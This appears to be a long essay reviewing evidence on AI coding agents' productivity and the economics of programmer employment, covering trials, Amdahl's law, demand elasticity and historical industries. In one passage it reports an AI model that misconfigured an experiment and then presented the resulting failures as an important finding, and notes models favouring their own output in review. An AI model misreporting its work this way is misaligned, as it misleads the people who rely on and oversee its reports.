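Whatever the others do, the company earns more by automating 65%. But when all seven do so, each earns $1,625 per job instead of $6,125, and more workers have lost their income. Knowing this doesn't change any company's best choice, and a promise to automate less has no effect unless somebody can enforce it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that a universal basic income or a tax on profits wouldn't change the decision either, because neither changes what a company gains from automating one more job. A tax of $30,000 per automated job would change it, because that equals the sales the other six companies lose.

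The result depends heavily on where displaced workers would have spent their money. Half is far too high a share for a single industry. A programmer at an insurance company spends very little of her pay on insurance from that company and its competitors. If displaced workers would have spent only 1% of their lost income on the seven companies' products, each company would automate 69.9% of its jobs, barely more than the 69.3% that would be best for all of them. Software developers hold only about 1% of American jobs, so replacing them alone would reduce total spending very little. The trap is a more serious possibility if AI displaces office workers throughout the economy at the same time.

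The effect can reverse if displaced workers move to better-paid jobs. Their spending then rises, and because each company gets only part of the extra sales, companies automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge this, but point to evidence that displaced workers have usually suffered large and lasting losses of income. Their basic model assumes that a company produces the same amount with AI as without it. In an extension, they drop this assumption and find that more productive AI makes the excess automation worse, because each company automates partly to take sales from its rivals, and those gains cancel out when all of them do it.

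## How much of a programmer's work do the tools now do?

An employer who cuts staff because of AI is relying on an estimate of how much work the tools can do. Researchers have tried to measure this since 2022, mostly by running trials that randomly select who may use AI or which tasks they may use it for.

### The early trials

Sida Peng and colleagues at Microsoft, GitHub and MIT published the first widely quoted trial in 2023. They asked 95 freelance programmers to write a small web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and the others took 161, so the tool cut the time by 55.8%. But GitHub was testing its own product, and the task suited Copilot because everyone started from scratch, Copilot was trained on public code that surely included many similar servers, and nobody had to maintain the result.

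Kevin Cui and colleagues studied developers doing their ordinary work in three field experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. Access to Copilot was assigned at random among 4,867 developers. Those with access completed about 26% more tasks a week, with a margin of error from roughly 6% to 46%. The researchers measured tasks by counting pull requests, which are batches of code that developers submit for review. A pull request can contain anything from a one-word correction to a month of work, so the count can also rise because developers submit smaller batches.

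In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, recruited 16 experienced open-source developers who worked on large projects they knew well. The developers listed 246 tasks they needed to do anyway, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterward they still thought it had saved 20%.

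That mistake is a reason to distrust surveys in which developers estimate their own gains. But the slowdown is uncertain, since METR's range was 2% to 39%, and it applies to early-2025 tools.

To reconcile these results, Michels and colleagues suggest that AI speeds up work on new code, but that the gains shrink or reverse on mature projects. That would explain why the freelancers, who started from empty files, gained so much while METR's developers lost time. But they note that no study in their review was designed to test the idea.

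### Developers who wouldn't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025. In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues explained in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they no longer trusted the trial's results.

The trial covered 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI now cut working time by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones, but neither estimate rules out a small slowdown. More developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to do half of their tasks without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some developers too.

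Between 30% and 50% of the developers who took part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided any task that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

A trial could underestimate how much time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take 5 hours each by hand and 4.5 with AI, and two tasks that take 20 hours each by hand and 2 with AI. AI would cut the total from 80 hours to 40, or by 50%. If the developer submits only the eight ordinary tasks, the trial will find a saving of 10%.

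One developer also finished none of the tasks METR had assigned to be done by hand, and others ran several agents at once and couldn't say how long each task had taken. METR concluded that its estimates were probably too low, and that developers were likely getting more out of AI than a year earlier. That seems right, but the refusals are weaker evidence than they look, because the developers in the first trial also believed that AI was saving them time.

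The second trial gives little support to the idea that AI helps most with new code. METR's new recruits worked on smaller and less mature projects than the original group, yet their measured gain was smaller. This result doesn't refute the idea either, because the two groups' ranges overlap and the groups may have withheld different kinds of tasks.

METR has since compared two AI models, which doesn't require anyone to work without AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave all participants the same job, to make a script for training a model run faster, and randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Because the task was fixed, participants couldn't keep the jobs AI does best out of the study. But the pilot doesn't measure how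 much faster either group was than people without AI, and a script's running time is unusually easy to score.

### More code, but little more finished software

Trials of single tasks can't show whether a whole company finishes more software. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied this with records of about 300 million work events at 718 companies, from January 2021 to March 2026. The companies adopted AI tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare each company's change after adoption with the change over the same months at companies that hadn't yet adopted the tools.

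Coding agents raised lines of code by 30% and pull requests by 23%, much more than earlier coding assistants did. But the number of issues that companies finished and put into use rose too little to distinguish from zero, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. The issues had not become bigger, judging by a statistical prediction of how long each would take an engineer. Even if finished work did rise by 12%, companies would still have written about 16% more code for each issue they finished (1.30 ÷ 1.12).

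Much of the extra code appears to have slowed down reviewers. After companies adopted agents, reviews took longer, and reviewers left more comments and sent back a larger share of changes for revision.

Companies choose when to adopt agents, so this is weaker evidence than a randomized trial. Chen and Stratton argue that the timing depended largely on how long security checks and legal approval took, which had little to do with how fast a company was growing. The records also end in March 2026, so they don't cover the latest models.

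DeepTech's Chinese article *MIT追踪10万名开发者，揭示了AI编程的转化真相* (2026) reports an even wider gap. According to its account of an MIT study of 100,000 developers, the amount of code grew 17-fold and the amount of software by only 30%. That is about 13 times as much code for the same amount of software. Either agents write much longer programs than people did, or most of their code never reaches a user.

### The share of code that AI writes

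These gaps are one reason to be careful with claims about how much code AI writes. Snap's chief executive said AI writes 65% of the company's new code, and Anthropic said Claude writes more than 80% of Anthropic's. METR put Claude Code's share of GitHub commits (saved changes) at about 4% in early 2026. All three figures could be accurate, because they are shares of different units in different places.

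AI's share of code can also rise without people coding any less. Suppose a company's programmers write 1,000 lines a week, and the company then adopts agents that add 9,000 lines a week. AI's share rises from zero to 90%, but the programmers still write as much code as before. If a good programmer could have written the agents' part in 1,500 lines, the 90% figure also exaggerates how much the agents added.

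Some lines of code matter more than others. If an online shop wants to let customers cancel orders, an agent might write 400 lines that display buttons, send emails and update the database, while the shop's programmer writes only the line that determines whether customers get their shipping fee back. AI would then have written over 99% of the lines, even though a person made the decision most likely to cause complaints.

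Compilers are the clearest evidence that the share of code machines write is a poor measure of how much of programming they do. By 1958 FORTRAN was producing more than half of the machine instructions for IBM 704s, and compilers now produce nearly all machine instructions. By that measure, machines would have taken over almost all of programming decades ago.

### Amdahl's law

In the payroll example, the gain from eliminating coding time depended on coding's share of the work. A rule that the computer designer Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967, for computers with several processors, also covers tools that only make coding faster. If a share *p* of the work becomes *k* times as fast and the rest stays the same, then

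speedup of the whole = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*)

If coding is 30% of the work, a tool that makes it instant would make the whole job 1/0.7, or about 1.43, times as fast, which is the most that faster coding alone can achieve. The table shows the speedup for other values.

| Coding's share of the work | Coding twice as fast | Coding ten times as fast | Coding instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 1.05 | 1.09 | 1.10 |
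| 30% | 1.18 | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 61% | 1.44 | 2.22 | 2.56 |

The top and bottom rows use the lowest and highest shares of developers' time spent coding in the studies that a 2019 paper summarized. The middle row is an assumption. The limit for one team can be more than twice the limit for another, though part of this spread probably comes from different definitions of coding.

Amdahl's law makes Chen and Stratton's result less surprising. If agents made coding 30% faster and coding was 30% of the work, finished work would rise by about 7%, well within the range their estimates allow.

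The law assumes that the rest of the work stays the same, but AI can add to it. Michels and colleagues cite data from software teams whose code review time rose by 441%. Suppose a job takes 100 hours, with 30 for coding and 5 for review. If coding falls to zero but review grows by 441%, to 27 hours, the job still takes 92 hours. Some of the reported increase may be time that code spent waiting for a reviewer, in which case working hours rose by less.

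The limit of 1.43 also holds only if the tools can't help with the other 70% of the work. To judge whether they can, we need evidence about how well agents do whole tasks.

### Whole tasks in late 2026

OpenAI published such evidence from its own laboratory in November. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the company estimated that in October its agents completed, without human help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

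Doubling the success rate can much more than double the time saved, because people have to check the failures as well. Suppose a researcher gives agents 100 tasks that would take three hours each, and spends half an hour checking every result. At a success rate of 23%, the agents save 69 hours and the checking takes 50, for a gain of 19 hours. At 46%, the gain is 88 hours. (This treats failed attempts as worthless, although some of them are probably a useful start.)

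OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegate. If they learned to give agents the tasks that agents are good at, the success rate would rise even if the model stayed the same. The researchers would still save time, but the higher success rate would be weaker evidence that agents can take over the remaining tasks.

The researchers value the agents highly. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes a survey of 101 people in which the median respondent said they would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. If a team's output is proportional to its size, that answer implies agents make each person at least 1.67 times as productive (1 ÷ 0.6). But this is another self-estimate, and the same researchers complained about the agents' judgment and "AI slop".

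Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested models on work that its own employees do, including data analysis, research planning and graphic design. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the results by the standards they would apply to a colleague. In October the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding than on tasks that required judgment.

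GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment but set the token budget too low for the models under test, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models. A person who reads the report without checking the setup would draw a false conclusion, so someone has to review even work that looks finished.

A score of 65% is therefore worth less than 65% of an employee's time. The value jumps once nobody needs to fix a model's work. That had already happened with one simple chart-making task, which Epoch removed from the test and partly automated in its daily work. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including the two newer ones named in its title, met the standard for employees.

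### Decide, execute, deliver

In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, published in June 2026, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare software development to a sandwich with three layers: decide, execute and deliver. They argue that AI compresses the middle layer, but that more capable models alone won't be enough to automate the outer two. They also cite Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, who says that executives overrate AI because they can build a quick prototype with it and don't see the 90% of the work needed to turn the prototype into a product.

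The online shop shows why the outer layers might be hard to automate. Before anyone writes the cancellation feature, the shop has to choose a refund rule, and the finance department may want a different one from customer service. A better model can describe the options more clearly, but it has no authority to choose between them. After the code is written, somebody has to check that it works with the payment company's system, release it without interrupting orders, and take responsibility for any wrong refunds.

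The opposing view is that agents are already moving into review, testing and operations, and OpenAI's success rates support it. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, which is operations work. They succeeded on only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models for users, which belongs in the "execute" layer. At least in this laboratory, the tasks with the lowest success rates were not all in the outer layers.

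The Rundown AI describes a similar case from Anthropic, in which Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired it and tested the repair, leaving an engineer to decide only whether to deploy it. Anthropic also estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad request while a person supervised. Claude supplied some of the ratings behind that estimate, so the exact figure may be off, but only a very large error would explain the whole increase.

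Some developers also use agents as reviewers. Michels and colleagues describe three developers who had about a hundred agents review every proposed change, issue and commit in their project. Their bill for 30 days was $1.3 million, about what it costs to employ 84 median US developers for a month. The example doesn't show that reviewing at this scale is worth the money.

Agents can also add to reviewers' work. Daniel Stenberg, who created the widely used program curl, ended its bug bounty because people kept submitting worthless reports written by AI. But he also said that skilled users had found deep security flaws with AI. In Epoch's November test, the models preferred their own output to better work by people. If they reviewed code with that bias, they would approve work that should be sent back for changes.

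### Has AI already sped up more than coding?

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining the company's data and interviewing its staff. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

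Four fifths of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would have made progress roughly 1.7 times as fast. That is above the limit of 1.43. If the estimate is right, either coding takes up much more than 30% of the work at Anthropic or AI has sped up other parts of it.

However, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. And Amdahl's law describes hours of work, whereas a model's scores also depend on computing power and on which ideas happen to succeed.

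OpenAI's charts suggest a smaller effect. In *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong points out that lines of code per contributor at OpenAI rose about eightfold, while the number of experiments per researcher nearly leveled off. Grendel1209 takes this as evidence against METR's conclusion about Anthropic. It does provide some evidence, but a shortage of computing power could also limit the number of experiments, and researchers may be using agents to design better ones.

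### What result would decide between the two views?

People can remain in charge of a layer while doing very little of its work. An engineer who used to spend four hours preparing a release and now spends two minutes approving one is still responsible for it. We can use Narayanan and Kapoor's claim to judge how much work is left for engineers only if it is about hours.

Researchers could test this by building on METR's comparison of two models. They could randomly assign software teams to an older or a newer model for six months and keep everything else the same. They would record the hours people spend on deciding, executing and delivering each change that reaches customers, then count the faults customers find.

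Suppose that with the older model each change takes 10 hours of people's time: 3 to decide, 3 to execute and 4 to deliver. If the newer model cuts execution to 1 hour and the outer layers, deciding and delivering, still take 7, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, the total falls to 8 hours. Even a perfect coding agent could then save only one more hour. The total could fall to 5 hours only if people also spent less time deciding and delivering. If that happened without an increase in faults, it would show that better models alone can reduce the time spent on the outer layers. If faults did increase, people might have stopped checking.

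## When does cheaper software mean fewer programmers?

If a software change that used to take 10 hours of programmers' time now takes 5, a company can do the same work with half as many programmers, or keep them all and produce twice as much software. Its choice depends largely on how much more software is worth paying for at the lower price. Economists measure this response by the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent.

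### A formula for jobs

Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, works out what elasticity means for employment in a model of the cloth industry, and the same steps apply to software. Suppose that each programmer begins to produce *g* times as much, that programmers' pay is the only cost, and that the price of software follows its cost. Then:

1. A program takes 1/*g* as much labor as before, so its price falls to 1/*g* of the old price.
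2. If the elasticity is *e* at every price, customers buy *g*^*e* times as many programs.
3. Each program needs only 1/*g* as much labor, so the number of programmers changes by a factor of *g*^*e* ÷ *g*, or *g*^(*e* − 1).

The table starts with 100 programmers who write 100 programs a year and shows what happens when their productivity doubles.

| Elasticity | Programs a year | Programmers | Change in employment |
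|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 141 | 71 | × 0.71 |
| 1 | 200 | 100 | × 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 283 | 141 | × 1.41 |

With an elasticity of exactly 1, the extra orders use up all the time saved. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* gives an extreme case with an elasticity of zero. Ten workers who each make one calculator a day become ten times as productive, but customers still want about ten calculators a day, so the firm dismisses nine of them.

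The effect on employment also depends on the size of the productivity gain. Chen and Stratton's data ruled out an increase of more than 12% in finished work after companies adopted coding agents. With a 12% gain, employment would fall by about 6% if the elasticity is 0.5 and rise by about 6% if it is 1.5. The two predictions would differ sharply only if productivity rose much further.

The formula also assumes that sellers pass on the whole saving. A software company with few competitors might keep its price the same and take the saving as profit. Its customers would then buy no more than before, and it would need half as many programmers whatever the elasticity. This matters less when a company writes software for itself, since it gets the saving directly. Narayanan and Kapoor say in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that most software engineers already work in-house at firms outside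 the software industry. The formula also leaves out changes in pay, which would absorb part of any change in demand.

### Costs other than programmers

Software companies also pay for computers, salespeople and support staff. Suppose that programmers account for 60% of the cost of a program. Doubling their productivity cuts that part to 30% of the original cost, so the price falls only to 70% of its old level. With an elasticity of 1.5, customers buy 0.7^(−1.5), or 1.71, times as many programs. Each takes half as much labor, so employment falls by 15%, whereas it rose by 41% with the same elasticity when programmers were the only cost.

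To keep all the programmers busy, sales would have to double in response to a 30% price cut. That requires an elasticity of

*e* = ln 2 ÷ (−ln 0.7) ≈ 1.94

Programmer employment grows only if the elasticity of demand for software is above this threshold. The threshold would come down again if AI also made sales and support cheaper, because the price of software would then fall further.

Paying for AI raises the threshold. A moderately heavy user might pay $14,400 a year for an agent, which would add about 8% to the full cost of employing a median US developer. The table shows the effect of doubling productivity at different costs.

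| Programmers' share of the old cost | Yearly cost of AI for each programmer | New price | Employment if *e* = 1.5 | Elasticity needed to keep all the jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Nothing | 0.50 | × 1.41 | 1.00 |
| 60% | Nothing | 0.70 | × 0.85 | 1.94 |
| 60% | 8% of a programmer's cost | 0.72 | × 0.81 | About 2.1 |
| 60% | As much as a programmer | 1.00 | × 0.50 | No elasticity is enough |

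In the last row, the company has replaced half of its programmers with AI that costs as much as they did. Software is no cheaper, so nobody orders more of it.

Cheaper tokens don't guarantee cheaper agents, because agents have been using more tokens. According to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), the average coding-agent request grew from 41,000 tokens in March 2026 to 118,000 in October, while the quality-adjusted price of tokens fell. If the price per token halves while requests grow that much, each request costs 44% more. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) reports that teams of agents use about seven times as many tokens as a standard session. Employers will accept such costs if the agents finish more work, but customers save less than the fall in token prices suggests.

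### When agents need no programmer

The formula can't hold for extremely large gains in productivity. With an elasticity of 1.5, it implies that a millionfold gain would multiply programming jobs by a thousand. But customers would run out of uses for software, and at some point the tools would work without a programmer. Bessen's model explicitly excludes such full automation. If AI completely replaces people in an occupation, demand for the product has no effect on employment there, because machines do the extra work.

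Bessen thought automation rarely replaced an occupation completely. Of the 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census, he found only one, elevator operator, that had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation. Others, such as boardinghouse keeper, disappeared because people stopped wanting the service. But the machines of that period could each do only a narrow range of tasks, and Bessen expected AI to replace more occupations completely in the longer run.

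Between assistance and complete replacement, the outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily employers can use one input in place of another. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, estimate it at 0.25 for AI and human effort in software, which is very low. In a standard production formula that weights the two equally and starts with equal amounts of each, an elasticity of 0.25 means that even unlimited AI could raise output by only 26% if the amount of human work stayed the same. Producing more software than that would require more human work.

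A low elasticity of substitution between programmers and machines protects programmers, but it may not stay low. In an example from *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), a technical improvement raises output from 10 to about 13.3 when machines substitute poorly for people, and to about 14.8 when they substitute more easily, because the gain then depends less on people. Demirer and colleagues' estimate applies to the tools and working methods they studied. An agent that could test, release and maintain software alone would raise the elasticity.

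*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labor market in which firms can hire either people or AI workers. With a demand elasticity of 1.5, unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points, and reduced hiring accounts for more of the lost jobs than layoffs do. With an elasticity of 4, the rise is 0.7 points, and with 8 it is too small to distinguish from zero. AI does about a third of the work in every case, but at high elasticities firms grow enough that AI fills new positions instead of existing ones. These results come from assumptions rather than observed firms, but they show again that an elasticity above 1 may not be enough to prevent job losses.

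### The Jevons paradox

In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines would increase coal use, because they made coal power cheaper and people found more uses for it. If a new engine needs half the coal to do the same work, but people do three times as much work, they burn 50% more coal. This effect is now called the Jevons paradox. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI tokens, concedes that the tax might weaken a similar effect in AI by keeping the price of AI up.

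Willison (2024) applied the idea to software engineers. He suggested that if AI made code much cheaper, demand for custom software might grow so much that companies would need more engineers. Each engineer would also produce more value, making the expense of hiring one easier to justify.

The paradox describes only the case in which demand is elastic enough, though people sometimes cite it as if it guaranteed this result. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) uses it as a way of thinking about software and leaves open whether demand will grow that much. The comparison with coal is also incomplete, because Jevons's improved engine still burned coal, whereas an agent that works alone doesn't use programmers. Adopting such an agent is more like a factory switching from a steam engine to a waterwheel, after which it can use far more power without buying any coal.

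### Cloth, steel and cars

Bessen's history of three American industries shows how the same technology can create jobs for decades and then destroy them. During the nineteenth century, output per cotton textile worker rose nearly thirtyfold. Americans bought a hundred times as much cotton cloth, so the industry needed more than three times as much labor. Employment in steel and car manufacturing also grew for decades while each worker's output rose quickly.

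Employment then fell. American makers of broadwoven cloth employed more than 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011. In steel, the number fell from more than 500,000 to 100,000. Imports caused some of these losses, especially from the 1980s and 1990s on, but Bessen attributes most of the decline to technology and changing demand. His estimates of elasticity, which he calls very rough, fell almost to zero in all three industries.

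| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

His explanation starts from the observation that people value some uses of a product more than others. When cloth was expensive, families bought it only for essential clothes. As it became cheaper, they bought more clothes, then curtains. Eventually their closets were full, and further price cuts saved them money but didn't lead them to buy much more.

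A small example shows how the same thing could happen to software. Suppose businesses in a city could use 1,000 new programs, with values spread evenly between nothing and $100,000. A business buys any program worth more than its price. Programmers cost $160,000 a year and are the only expense.

| Programs per programmer each year | Price of a program | Programs bought | Programmers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
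| 2 | $80,000 | 200 | 100 |
| 4 | $40,000 | 600 | 150 |
| 8 | $20,000 | 800 | 100 |
| 16 | $10,000 | 900 | 56 |

The first doubling of productivity creates 50 jobs and the second removes them, even if both come from the same kind of tool. When a program costs $80,000, most useful programs are still too expensive to write, but by the time the cost falls to $20,000, businesses already have most of the programs they want.

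Bessen points out that when demand is elastic, faster technical progress makes employment grow faster. That is true in the upper rows of the table, but faster progress also uses up the unmet demand sooner. An eightfold gain all at once would take the city from 100 programmers to 56 without the period of growth in between. Bessen limited his conclusions to the next ten or twenty years, partly because markets may become saturated in this way.

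Bessen also tested the theory on a more recent technology, computers. In *Automation and Jobs* (2017), he found that from 1984 to 2007, computer use was associated with job losses in manufacturing industries but with a weak increase in employment elsewhere. That fits his view that demand for manufactured goods was closer to being met.

### How elastic is demand for software?

Narayanan and Kapoor call software "highly price elastic" but give no figure for the elasticity. They contrast it with farming, where machines eliminated most of the jobs because people can eat only so much. The amount of software, they note, has grown a millionfold, and a modern car runs about a hundred million lines of code. This growth is good evidence that people have found many uses for software, but not that lower prices were the reason.

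Bessen (2026) comes closest to an estimate in *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs*. He calculates that US software output, adjusted for price changes, has grown by about 9.3% a year. Output per developer rose by 150% from 2003 to 2025, or about 4.3% a year. If prices fell as fast as productivity rose, and if lower prices caused all of the growth in output, the price elasticity of demand was a little over 2.

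That second condition is very doubtful. Incomes rose over those years, computers got cheaper, and inventions such as the smartphone created new uses for software. If these accounted for 5 of the 9.3 percentage points, lower prices caused the other 4.3, and the elasticity was only about 1. The estimate could also be too low. If prices fell more slowly than productivity rose, buyers must have responded more strongly to each price cut. We therefore can't determine from Bessen's data which side of the threshold software is on.

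Bessen's figures show how fast productivity would have to grow before jobs declined. From 2022 to 2025, output per developer grew by 6.0% a year, up from 3.9% before ChatGPT but still slow enough for employment to rise. If agents raised that growth to 12% a year and output kept growing by 9.3%, employment would fall by about 2.4% a year. Bessen finds it hard to see why a 50% gain in productivity would reduce jobs when larger gains in the past did not. He expects demand to keep up, but says it might not if people no longer wanted new or better software.

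In *We are all Product Engineers now*, Seldo (2026) openly assumes that there is "no upper bound to how much software we need". The examples are dentists, schools and government departments, which have bad websites and can't afford better ones at current prices. Seldo also argues that developers wouldn't earn so much if demand weren't practically infinite.

The dentists are good evidence of unmet demand. But a dentist who values a better website at $3,000 will buy one when the price falls from $10,000 to $2,000, and if the price then falls to $200, probably won't buy the nine more it would take to keep spending at $2,000. Programmers' high pay is weaker evidence of unmet demand, because it shows that programmers are scarce relative to demand at today's prices, not how much more software people would order if it were cheaper.

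Elasticity probably differs between kinds of software. Across four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total use. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that consumer apps compete for a nearly fixed amount of attention, while businesses still have plenty of processes to automate. If so, a company that makes phone games could need fewer programmers while an insurer needs more.

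### Early losses may mislead

Even if demand is elastic, jobs may disappear before new ones replace them. An employer can use an agent on an existing product right away, but a new product needs a plan, money and months of development before it employs many people. In the model in *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026), AI makes existing production more efficient and new projects easier to start at the same time, but new projects still take time to become active production.

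The early losses in this model depend partly on whether becoming richer changes how much people want to work. If it doesn't, paid hours rise immediately, even in existing products, and after 15 years total hours are 2.3% higher than they would have been. So programming jobs could fall early on even if demand is elastic, though such a fall would not be evidence of elastic demand.

Buyers might also wait for prices to fall. In *Programming Deflation*, Kent Beck asks whether companies should delay software projects because the tools will soon be cheaper. Suppose a program costs $100,000 today and will cost $50,000 in a year. A company should wait if it expects to gain $30,000 from using the program during that year, but order now if it expects to gain $80,000. Falling prices can therefore reduce orders for a while, particularly for programs of modest value, even if they increase orders later.

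### Demand has always grown before

The best historical argument against expecting fewer programmers is that people have wrongly expected this several times before. Compilers, software packages, website builders and cloud services all made some programming work unnecessary, but employers went on to hire more programmers. O'Reilly thinks the same will happen with AI. If it makes programmers ten times as productive but creates twenty times as many opportunities for programming, he writes, the world will need twice as many programmers. In that example, the elasticity is about 1.3 if programmers' pay is the only thing that affects the price.

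O'Reilly also points out that when a process becomes cheaper, people often use the savings to improve quality. Computers are far faster than when Pixar made its first film, but one frame of a recent Marvel film may take as long to render as that entire film did, because studios used the extra power for more realistic fur, water and clouds. If programming becomes cheaper, customers may likewise ask for better software instead of the same software at a lower price.

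This record is substantial evidence. It covers several kinds of tools over seventy years, and a forecaster who simply predicted growth would have done much better than Simon or the makers of The Last One. Still, the past growth had causes that may not be repeated.

Cheaper hardware was one reason demand for programs grew. For a company in 1960 with a $2 million computer and a $250,000 payroll program, halving the cost of the program would have cut the total bill by less than 6%, while halving the cost of the computer would have cut it by 44%. Much of the growth in demand must have come from buyers who could now afford a machine to run programs on. Most offices now have computers, so there are fewer such buyers left.

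New markets such as the web, smartphones and cloud computing also gave programmers work that did not exist before, and cheaper programming was only part of the reason. AI may be the next such market. O'Reilly reports that Sierra, which sells AI agents for customer service, has to assign a team of engineers to each customer. He expects that connecting agents to one another and to existing institutions will keep programmers busy for at least a decade. But a new market may not appear each time demand in an old one is met.

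The earlier tools also needed programmers to use them, or at least to build what other people used, whereas a coding agent can work directly from a customer's request. Past growth in programming jobs is therefore weak evidence about what happens when customers can do without programmers.

Finally, several waves of growth don't show how much growth is left. By 1900, better machines had brought more jobs for cotton workers for many decades, but those jobs later disappeared. In the table of programs and prices, employment grows by half just before it begins to fall.

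### When customers build their own software

Demand for software could be highly elastic and still create few programming jobs if customers build the extra programs themselves with agents. Malo and colleagues list the costs a customer has to compare. The cost of buying includes the price, integration with other systems, administration, and dependence on one supplier. The cost of building includes writing, checking, hosting and maintaining the program, switching to it, and the expected losses from failures.

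Suppose a department of 50 people pays $20 a month each for a screen recorder, or $36,000 over three years, plus $2,000 for setup, for a total of $38,000. A programmer could write a simpler one for $40,000. Checking it and switching to it would cost $5,000, hosting and maintenance would cost $12,000, and a 10% risk of a $20,000 failure adds $2,000, for a total of $59,000, so the department buys the product. If an agent cuts the cost of writing the software to $4,000, the total drops to $23,000, and the department builds its own. Even if the code were free, the other costs would still come to $19,000, so the department would still buy a product that cost less than that over three years.

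If customers build a share *c* of all programs without professional help, and programmers' pay is otherwise the only cost, the formula for programming jobs becomes

change in employment = (1 − *c*) × *g*^(*e* − 1)

If productivity doubled and the elasticity of demand were 2, the world would use four times as much software. Programming employment would double if programmers wrote all of it, stay the same if customers built half of it themselves, and fall by half if customers built three quarters.

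Customers have begun to make this choice, but it isn't yet clear how often. Malo and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey from May and June 2026, with 1,719 responses, in which 32% reported that their employer had skipped at least one software purchase because coding agents let it make its own version. Respondents would count toward that 32% even if their employer had skipped only one purchase out of hundreds. In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, 77% of the 13,338 developers who build software in-house made small scripts, while only 18.6% said they were replacing paid vendors.

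US spending shows no shift so far toward software that firms write for themselves. Its share of software investment fell from 14.0% in 2022 to 13.3% in 2025, while packaged software rose from 46.3% to 49.6%. But the official statistics value in-house software by what firms pay their developers, so they probably won't count a tool that an accountant builds with an AI agent.

Writing a program also takes much less time than making it dependable. In the autumn of 2026, an open-source group produced the Craft suite, 12 applications meant to compete with products such as Photoshop and Excel. The suite grew to 2.6 million lines of code in 12 days of public development, much of it written by AI, but in its plans the group rated the typical application only 50% ready for real work.

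Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect customers to take over programming. They note that FORTRAN, COBOL and the database language SQL all came with hopes of opening programming to everyone, and say that "it never happened" because the barrier is judgment and accountability, not learning a notation. "Never" is too strong, since FORTRAN let engineers write their own programs and spreadsheets let managers do many jobs without programmers. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger for large systems, where mistakes are expensive and somebody has to answer for them.

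Some customers who build their own software will employ programmers to do it, which could increase the number of jobs. Suppose a vendor's 20 programmers write one product for 1,000 companies, and 300 of these companies have their own programmers build and maintain a simple version instead. If each version takes a tenth of one programmer's time, the 300 companies need 30 programmers, more than the vendor employs. They need none if office managers using AI agents can do the same work.

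## Has demand for programmers fallen?

The number of programming jobs could rise or fall as software gets cheaper, and hires, headcount and pay are the best evidence of which is happening. American companies advertise far fewer programming jobs than in early 2022, but the slump began before AI could write much code. According to Indeed's *2025 Tech Talent Report* (2025), tech job postings on the site rose to more than double their February 2020 level by early 2022, then fell to 36% below that February 2020 level by July 2025.

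*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (November 2026), by Lindsey Raymond of MIT and Eleanor Dillon of Microsoft Research, is the most convincing attempt to isolate AI's part in that slump. It follows 5,414 companies, which employ 38% of American programmers, from January 2021 to June 2025.

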